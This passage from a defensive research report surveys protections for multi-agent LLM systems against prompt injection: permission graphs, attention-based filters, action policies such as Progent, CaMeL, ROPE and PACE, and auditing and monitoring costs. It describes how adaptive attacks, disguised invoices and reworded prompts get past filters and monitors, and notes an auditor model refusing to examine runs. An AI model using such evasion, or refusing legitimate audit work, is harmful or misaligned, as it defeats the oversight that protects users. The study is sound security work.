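A system can also restrict which agents may call which others, whatever their messages contain. These permissions form a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it may start or instruct. If no path leads from the agents that read untrusted text to the agents that can do serious damage, an instruction planted in that text can't travel from the first group to the second.

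Google's triage agent had no official way to call the second agent, but a path existed because one agent could write comments and the other started in response to them. A useful graph therefore has to include shared files, forums and comment threads, as well as direct calls. Software outside the agents also has to enforce the graph.

Making agents act in a fixed order gives little protection on its own. Triedman and colleagues tested a version of AutoGen that did this. The main attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, because the agent that could run code still got its turn.

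A comparison of two software-writing systems suggests that the content of each step matters more. MetaGPT passes work along a chain, and He, Lin and colleagues attacked it successfully at least 75% of the time, whichever agent they targeted. ChatDev also specifies the goal and expected output of each phase. Attacks through its chief executive and chief product officer agents never succeeded, while attacks through its programmer and chief technology officer agents, which help write the code, succeeded 45% to 69% of the time. A narrow task seems to have stopped an agent from passing on irrelevant instructions, but it couldn't protect the phase in which the agent's job was to add code.

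A fixed graph suits the expense assistant because its work is predictable. The supplier-checking subagent can answer the orchestrator but can't call the payment tool or start another agent. A fixed graph would be much less useful on a platform such as Microsoft's, where agents are meant to find and contact one another freely. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how often an agent may forward a message, which would disrupt such a platform less than a fixed graph would.

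### Scoring messages by attention

A fourth approach judges messages by their effect on a model's internal state. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that untrustworthy messages tend to attract more of a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the next one. Different attention heads, which compute these weights separately, responded to different faults.

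For head *h* in layer *l*, their method combines the weights α that the final token gives to the tokens of message *M*:

Attn(*M*) = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/*n*)

The system then averages each attention head's result across the layers. Six simple classifiers use these averages to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any score exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message. For factual claims near the threshold, it also consults a separate model with access to Google Search.

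In a fully connected group of agents answering physics questions, the filter reduced the success rate of an agent-in-the-middle attack from 94.6% to 23.5%. Across all tests, it blocked between 6.7% and 9.6% of messages on questions that the system had answered correctly without an attack. According to the paper, the filter lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when no attack was present, but the paper's results show losses of 0.8 to 4.1 points.

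The system can also remove any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the latest 20 questions. This removed every agent affected by an attack and no others, and reduced the success rate of agent-in-the-middle attacks to 2.5% or less. An attacker who interfered with only some of the messages might stay below the limit. In an agent-in-the-middle attack, the removed agent is a victim, so the attacker could move on to another agent.

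These scores measure the quality of a message, not the authority behind it. The comment that started Google's second agent looked like a relevant request in the project's usual format, so it might well have passed a check based on quality scores. To block it, the system needed information that a stranger had prompted it.

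## Do the checks hold against attackers who know them?

Many published results for filters and policies come from AgentDojo, which uses a fixed set of planted instructions, so they don't show how well a defence would hold up against an attacker who has studied it. Testing on a fixed set gives the average success rate of the texts in it, but a determined attacker looks for the text most likely to succeed among all those they could write. A defence can block every text in the set even when another text would get past it almost every time.

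Fixed sets of attacks also become easier for models to resist over time. Li and colleagues, who built the AgentDyn benchmark, suspect that many newer models have trained on widely used attack templates, including AgentDojo's standard one. The research institute AI4I (2026) found a similar pattern in jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful material out of a model. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each frontier model, fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came after another model had rewritten the refused prompt, usually once or twice.

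### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. Adaptive attacks beat all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

Several of the twelve defenses were filters or training methods for agents. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to ignore planted instructions, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the detectors Prompt Guard and ProtectAI, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant detector. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of scenarios, the human attackers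 collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%.

Other defences have weakened in the same way. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% on AgentDojo to 30% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' harder test. Brito and Baquero's cache filters caught none of the attacks adapted to them.

How much this matters to a company depends on who might attack it. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers who had ample computing power and could see some detectors' confidence scores after each attempt. A fraudulent print shop would probably have neither advantage. They argue that security researchers normally assume the attacker knows the design, and that a defence isn't strong if a day on rented processors can defeat it. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Because they assumed such capable attackers, their figures are poor forecasts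 of how often real attacks will succeed, but good evidence against the claims of near-zero risk.

None of the twelve defences enforces a policy on an agent's actions the way CaMeL and Progent do. The results are evidence against relying on readers or on training alone, but they don't show whether restrictions on actions would hold.

### How risk grows with attempts

Recent models resist planted instructions much better than the models of 2025. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised Anthropic's system card (its published assessment) for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These results are from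 June, before the upgrade announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and the 0.41% could be a rate per scenario or per attempt. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰).

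Risk also depends on which channel the agent uses, so a good result in one doesn't show that the others are safe. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

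An older set of figures shows more clearly how risk accumulates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and describes them as coming from coding environments. The table compares these results with two calculations. The first assumes that every attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success. The second assumes that 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and that attempts on the rest never succeed.

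| Attempts | Reported | Same chance every time | Some scenarios vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The first calculation uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *k* is the number of attempts. It greatly overestimates the risk at 100 attempts. If scenarios differ in difficulty, attacks succeed early in the easy ones, and the remaining attempts go to scenarios that are harder or impossible. Attempts may also resemble one another, so a model that resists one is likely to resist the next.

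The second calculation fits well, but it doesn't prove that 37% of scenarios are safe. A scenario where each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success would look almost the same as a safe one after 100 attempts. A different kind of attack might also succeed where all of these failed.

For the expense assistant, the number of attempts matters because the print shop can change its website as often as it likes. A success rate of 4.7% might seem acceptable for one claim, but it would understate the risk from a supplier who submits claims every week. The calculations also assume that nobody responds to failed attempts, whereas a company that investigates the first few suspicious pages may stop the attacker before the hundredth attempt.

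### One small test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested restrictions on actions mostly with fixed benchmarks, the same method that made the twelve defences look strong. They ran an adaptive test of Progent's rules for tool calls, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office tasks.

Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then aimed an attack at the model that can widen Progent's rules during a task. The planted text presented a harmful action as routine and already authorised, to get the model to permit it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

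The difference between 4.2% and 2.6% is too small to mean much. Narisetty and colleagues used eight user tasks from each of the three groups and ran everything three times. Their percentages correspond to about 17 successes for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without Progent, so the comparison depends entirely on the banking and Slack tasks.

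A low success rate may also reflect a weak attack. The researchers raise the possibility that the disguise meant to persuade the model that writes the rules also gave the agent less reason to act, since the text no longer sounded like a command. They used a single template and didn't test attacks that use only permitted tools. A stronger agent might be more exposed, because it could carry out more complicated instructions, or it might be better at recognising the attack.

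Progent's developers had found attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% in adaptive tests with GPT-4o, so the new result agrees with theirs. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of defence, but they present the result as one preliminary data point. They also report that the defence reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

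### Attacks that adapt automatically

AutoDojo tests both filters and restrictions on actions with the same adaptive attacker, which allows a broader comparison. The attacker is a language model that writes a planted text and revises it over six rounds. The only feedback it gets is the number of times the text succeeded, and it isn't told which defence it faces. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for agents running GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo tasks. DRIFT plans the permitted sequence of tool calls from the user's request, but a model judges whether to allow departures from that sequence.

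| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Removes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites tool results | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. Against Progent it succeeded 7.7% of the time, no better than the fixed attack. That result probably understates the risk, because the researchers developed their attacks against a version of Progent in which a cheaper model wrote the rules, then tested them on the standard version.

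CaMeL protected the agents best overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues explain that CaMeL and a newer system, ROPE, track where information came from, so rewording an attack can't defeat them if their policies are correct. ROPE blocks a sensitive argument, such as a payee, unless its value came from the user. It reduced utility by at most seven percentage points, though several of AutoDojo's developers also built ROPE.

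In one case, a user asked an agent to pay a bill, but an attacker had changed the account named on it. PIGuard removed the standard version of the attack because it contained obvious commands to the AI. The adapted version looked like an ordinary invoice, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. ROPE's rule would apply to both versions because the account number came from the bill in each. It would also block the payee on a genuine bill unless the user had given or approved it.

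These attacks succeeded less often against a more capable model, but they still sometimes worked. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding PIGuard reduced this to zero but lowered utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attack then succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack had without PIGuard.

AutoDojo's figures are not upper limits either. Its 28.0% attack success rate against PIGuard is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found with a different model and a better-informed attacker. More rounds also raised AutoDojo's rate against PIGuard somewhat, from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

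### Safe because the agent does nothing

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent rarely does anything. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so a defence that forces the agent to follow its first plan does little harm to its performance there. Every task in AgentDyn requires such a change, and the tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for agents running GPT-4o, using a fixed attack.

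| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 37.80% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 0.83% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 1.69% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it writes its program before reading any data. The result was the same on the other three models in the main comparison. Progent often failed to assign the right permissions when the set of tools was larger, and over a long task these errors eventually blocked nearly every useful tool.

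Li and colleagues made the test harder for these systems by instructing agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. They did this because agents otherwise stopped to ask and left tasks incomplete. A company could let its assistant ask before an unexpected step, which might recover some of the lost utility, but someone would have to judge each request.

Meta SecAlign was much more useful, completing 55.00% of the AgentDyn tasks. Because only 8.98% of attacks succeeded, Li and colleagues consider it one of the more practical choices. But they used a fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against the same model to 96% on AgentDojo. A company that chose a defence from the AgentDyn results alone could pick one that a determined attacker can easily beat.

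Ma and colleagues also ran their adaptive attack on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard, from 8.2% to 19.1% against ProtectAI and from 3.6% to 7.7% against DRIFT. Adapting the attack made little difference against Progent or ROPE. But Progent's utility was below 7% even without an attack, so its resistance is weak evidence that a useful agent could be equally safe. ROPE was the only effective defence that avoided a large loss of utility, which makes it a good candidate for independent testing.

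### What the attacker has to achieve

An attacker needs a text that the reader accepts and that still makes the agent do what the attacker wants. The attacker can try unlimited wordings, but these two requirements can conflict. When Ma and colleagues told the attacking model why its attempts had failed and gave it PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model had optimized for passing the filter and produced texts that the agent was less likely to follow.

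A more capable filter makes it harder for attackers to find prompts that get past it, but filtering has a theoretical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models will follow harmful prompts that no filter with less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model or rules that don't judge the text, and it doesn't show how common such prompts would be in practice.

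If the policy forbids the action the attacker wants, and the system checks every action against that policy, no wording can make the agent take that action, however many times the attacker tries. The attacker instead has to find a harmful action that the policy allows, change the policy, make the system treat untrusted data as trusted, or find a route that the check doesn't cover.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that manage computer networks. An attacker could add text to the tickets and logs the agents read, such as a claim that a manager had approved a dangerous change. Three small models each faced 80 such scenarios. With no defence, they chose an unsafe action 82.5% of the time. When a second model judged each proposed action without seeing the planted text, the rate was 10%. A rule that looked up the approval in a separate record let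 none of the 240 attacks through and allowed all the genuine changes.

The researchers assumed that attackers couldn't alter the approval records, and the rule's perfect score depends on that. An attacker who knew about the rule would have no reason to keep improving the ticket's wording and would instead try to get a false approval into the record, perhaps by deceiving the person who grants approvals. In the expense assistant, the equivalent attack would be to change the bank account in an employee's payroll record. If that worked, the payment rule would accept the thief's account on every later claim until someone corrected the record.

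## Where to put checks and what they cost

Even a rule that no wording can defeat protects only the channels where a company applies it. To choose those channels, the company can draw its system as a graph and look for the smallest set of channels that covers every path from an untrusted source to a consequential action (the minimum cut).

### The smallest cut for an expense claim

The expense assistant's main untrusted sources are the receipt, the policy collection and the print shop's website. Its consequential actions are making a payment, sending an email and requesting a web address, which could leak data.

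The channels into the payment, email and web tools form a cut of three. No smaller cut exists, because these three paths have no channel in common:

- Receipt → orchestrator → payment
- Policy collection → orchestrator → email
- Website → subagent → web request

The three channels that carry the sources into the system also form a cut, so in this drawing the company can guard either end equally well. But the drawing leaves out tool descriptions, saved memories and instruction files, which would raise the number of incoming channels to six and leave the outgoing channels at three. A company can probably list its agent's tools more easily than everything the agent reads, although it can overlook outgoing channels too, as the leak through `ping` shows.

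Checks also differ in cost. If the cost of cutting each channel is known, standard algorithms can quickly find the lowest-cost cut in a graph. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) considers a harder problem, in which a defence can break each dangerous chain of events when text is written, read or acted on. Finding the lowest-cost combination is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and designers may be unable to list every chain. The paper instead chooses where to break the chain for each kind of channel. For example, its defence blocks untrusted text from being written to configuration files. When an agent has to read outside content, the defence allows the reading and then limits the agent's riskier abilities.

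A set of controls that would stop a compromise in theory may be hard to enforce in practice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models a hidden compromise that can reach agents by several routes. One reliable authorisation gate outside the agents would block every route. Without a gate or another control that covers every route, defenders have to isolate several channels at once, and a failure in any of them can reopen a route.

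Software can help with the drawing. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) traces an operation in an agent's code back to the sources that may influence it, though such a link doesn't show that the operation is unsafe. *Airlock* (2026) computes cuts while agents are running, to isolate compromised agents before their actions take effect. Its graph covers only current work and one possible next step, so it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

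### Near the source or near the action

A check on the print shop's page can remove the planted line before any model reads it, but it has to classify the text without information about what the agent will do in response. A check on the payment tool can compare the actual payee and amount with the payroll record. It doesn't receive the page, so it can't show why the orchestrator chose that payee, and it can't repair a report that the planted line has already corrupted.

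Checks near the source may be getting less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and persuasive text can look like ordinary business correspondence.

Some products check both an agent's inputs and its actions. Anthropic describes an automatic mode for Claude Code in which one detector scans tool results and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to hijack the agent. A separate classifier judges each action before it runs. mbgsec (2026), a security blog, explains that Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't influence it to approve something harmful. The classifier therefore has less information about the cause of an action.

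### PACE: checking the call just before it runs

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the check near the action a record of where each value came from. The paper argues that reviewing a tool in advance can't replace this check. Suppose a mail tool sends whatever text the model writes. The tool's description could instruct the model to fill in a template or to copy a password from its context. The code is the same either way, so reviewing it can't distinguish the safe tool from the dangerous one. Just before the call runs, the system has the actual arguments, the user's request and the history of the run, and it can still stop the call.

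PACE makes two checks at that moment. The path check adds the proposed call to a graph of the run and looks for routes from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. If it finds any, it computes the cheapest cut. Earlier events can't be undone, so only the current call's channels are available:

cost of cut = min(cost of blocking the call, cost of severing every tainted argument)

The second option is rarely available. Replacing a tainted payee wouldn't be enough if the same untrusted text had also persuaded the model to make the payment, so the cut is nearly always made at the call itself.

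The effect check compares the call with permissions derived from the user's request. It tests nine conditions, including whether the request authorises the action and whether the action stays within budget. If the path check blocks a call that passes the effect check, PACE can restore the call.

The table gives results for Qwen-3.8-27B on samples of 198 AgentDojo cases and 60 AgentDyn cases.

| Checks | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility |
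|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

By itself, the path check made the agent nearly useless, because an agent that has read outside text can make few untainted calls. On AgentDyn, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. The full system completed tasks there only because the effect check restored calls that the path check would have blocked. Each time it does so, PACE can no longer guarantee that no untrusted path reaches the action. Li and colleagues prove the guarantee for a stricter version that never restores blocked calls, but they didn't test that version. Their results therefore support comparing each action with the user's request much more strongly than they support computing cuts during a run.

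On the complete benchmarks, PACE's utility was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent, so the large loss on the AgentDyn sample may be unusual. The highest attack success rate on AgentDojo ranged from 0% to 8.1%, depending on the model. The comparisons with rival systems are less convincing, because CaMeL let through up to 36.1% of attacks in these tests but almost none in most other tests.

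In a further test on 30 AgentDojo cases, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 21 without a defence and in none with PACE. In all 30, the attacker wanted something the user's request didn't authorise, which is true of only about 60% of AgentDojo's combinations of task and attack. The test therefore didn't cover attacks such as putting a false account number on a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. Li and colleagues give no figures for the delay PACE adds.

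### The price of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents exchange 100,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor that catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 95 real alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts will be real. Catching every malicious message would barely change that share, but reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to about 49%. When attacks are rare, a company that has to investigate every alert therefore gains more from fewer false alarms than from better detection.

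False alarms also interrupt harmless tasks. If a task involves 40 messages and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, with independent errors, it will interrupt 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, of harmless tasks. In practice, the errors may not be independent. A harmless phrase in a company's standard invoice might set off the monitor every time. At the same overall false alarm rate, this would interrupt fewer tasks but stop the same ones repeatedly.

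The number of checks matters as much as their accuracy. If processing an expense claim takes one call through each of the three channels in the action-side cut, a monitor with the same 1% false-alarm rate will interrupt only about 3% of honest claims.

Asking a person to approve each action isn't a dependable alternative. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%.

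Anthropic reduces false alarms by running its classifier in two stages. A fast filter checks every action, and a slower stage rechecks the ones it flags. In the figures mbgsec quotes, the fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of real traffic, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the slower stage also cleared some actions that the filter had correctly flagged, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Even a 0.4% false alarm rate, if it applies independently to each action, would interrupt about 15% of harmless 40-action tasks.

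### Auditing only the risky actions

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) reduces computation in the first stage by using fixed rules instead of a model. Some rules check only the pending action, such as whether a shell command matches a certain pattern. Others also check earlier events, such as whether an agent received sensitive data before trying to send something out.

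When a rule matches, an auditor model receives the task, the recent history and the pending action, and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action and stops the agent.

The model that serves as the auditor also writes the rules and its own instructions. It starts with one broad rule and a general set of instructions, and revises them after studying missed attacks and false alarms. The system keeps a revision only if it raises the score

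*J* = detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (*C* / *C*₀)

where *C* is the average number of tokens the auditor uses per run and *C*₀ is the number it used at the start.

The main test replayed 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. In 81 of them, an agent had done something unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
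|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| First version of the rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Selective auditing used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs. Its false alarm rate of 5.9% reflects only four of 68 safe runs, and the rate was 24.2% on a separate set of runs. Even at 5.9%, if one run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about one in 80 flagged runs would actually be unsafe.

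The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the selective version missed. In five of them, no rule selected the action that mattered. Two of those actions were browser clicks logged only by element number, so the rules had no information about which button the agent had pressed.

The detection rates also depend on how Zhang and colleagues counted refusals. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes refused to examine a run that contained harmful material, and they counted each refusal as an alarm. Refusals accounted for 14 of the selective version's 59 detections. Without them, its detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is safer than ignoring it, but someone might be able to stop honest work by planting text that makes the auditor refuse.

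In two simulated multi-agent systems, selective auditing caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. It used 82% fewer tokens in one system and 86% fewer in the other. Saving tokens was easy in these tests because the harmless runs contained almost nothing that matched a rule.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

A company could also run two checks on every action and block any that either check flags. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks will get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% will still get through, and the company will have paid for a second check that catches nothing the first one missed.

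Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, give the general formula. If the checks miss attacks with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

Pr(both miss) = *p*_A *p*_B + ρ √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

Checks built on the same model are likely to make correlated errors because they share training and weaknesses. An injection that deceives the orchestrator may also deceive an auditor that runs the same model. The correlation needn't be complete, since the auditor has a different task. For example, PromptArmor used GPT-4.1 to detect injections that GPT-4.1 followed when acting as the agent.

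Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. In the main test, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges and was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member.

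With that correlation, two checks that each miss 10% would together miss about 4.5%. This is only a rough guide because Kohli's models weren't detecting attacks, and an attacker would look for text that gets past both checks.

A model auditor is better paired with a check that uses no model. A well-written page won't change the result of a program that compares the payee with the payroll record. But both checks can still fail together if they get the payroll record through the same faulty connection.

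Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the system it audits, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's auditor would get 0 if it used the audited company's own model. They also calculate that an internal audit with the same kind of model and ordinary logs would report only 5.9% of the faults that the audited agent missed and the logs could reveal. That figure depends on assumed values, and other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%.

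### What an audit record should contain

An auditor also needs a record of what the system did and the information available to each check at the time. For the print-shop claim, a usable record would include the following.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The employee's note exactly as typed |
| Proposed action | The payee, amount and memo sent to the payment tool |
| Sources | Where each value came from and what influenced it |
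| Versions | The model, tool description and policy in use |
| Decision | Which checks ran, their verdicts and their reasons |
| Result | Whether the payment went through, was blocked or has an unknown status |
| Coverage | Whether the record is complete and what it leaves out |

The "unknown" status matters because a payment tool may crash after sending money but before confirming the payment. If the record listed the payment as failed, the assistant might pay again.

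The coverage entry addresses incomplete recordings, which protection against tampering can't fix. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a service that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 of them because their recordings might have been incomplete. Most of those recordings had reached a size limit. A signature on such a recording would be valid, but the recording would be evidence only of what the service had captured.

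Agents shouldn't be able to edit these records, so Zhang and colleagues store them in a separate system that only accepts additions. This doesn't stop the company that runs the system from changing them. For stronger evidence, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend signing each important record and having an outside party witness a digest of the log, to make later changes detectable. They note that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

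Better records can make privacy worse. A complete history of the assistant's work would put bank details, receipts and perhaps the salary file in one place that a thief could target. A model auditor may also send parts of that history to an outside provider. A log designed to reveal every change is a poor place for data that a company may later have to delete.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest giving the strongest protection only to the records an audit's conclusions depend on. A company could also keep personal data in a separate store with a deletion date and put only a digest in the permanent log. The digest would need to be computed from both the data and a random secret, because otherwise someone could recover a salary by computing the digest of every plausible figure. Once the company deleted the data and the secret, an auditor could still confirm that a record had existed, but could no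 longer check whether the payment was right.
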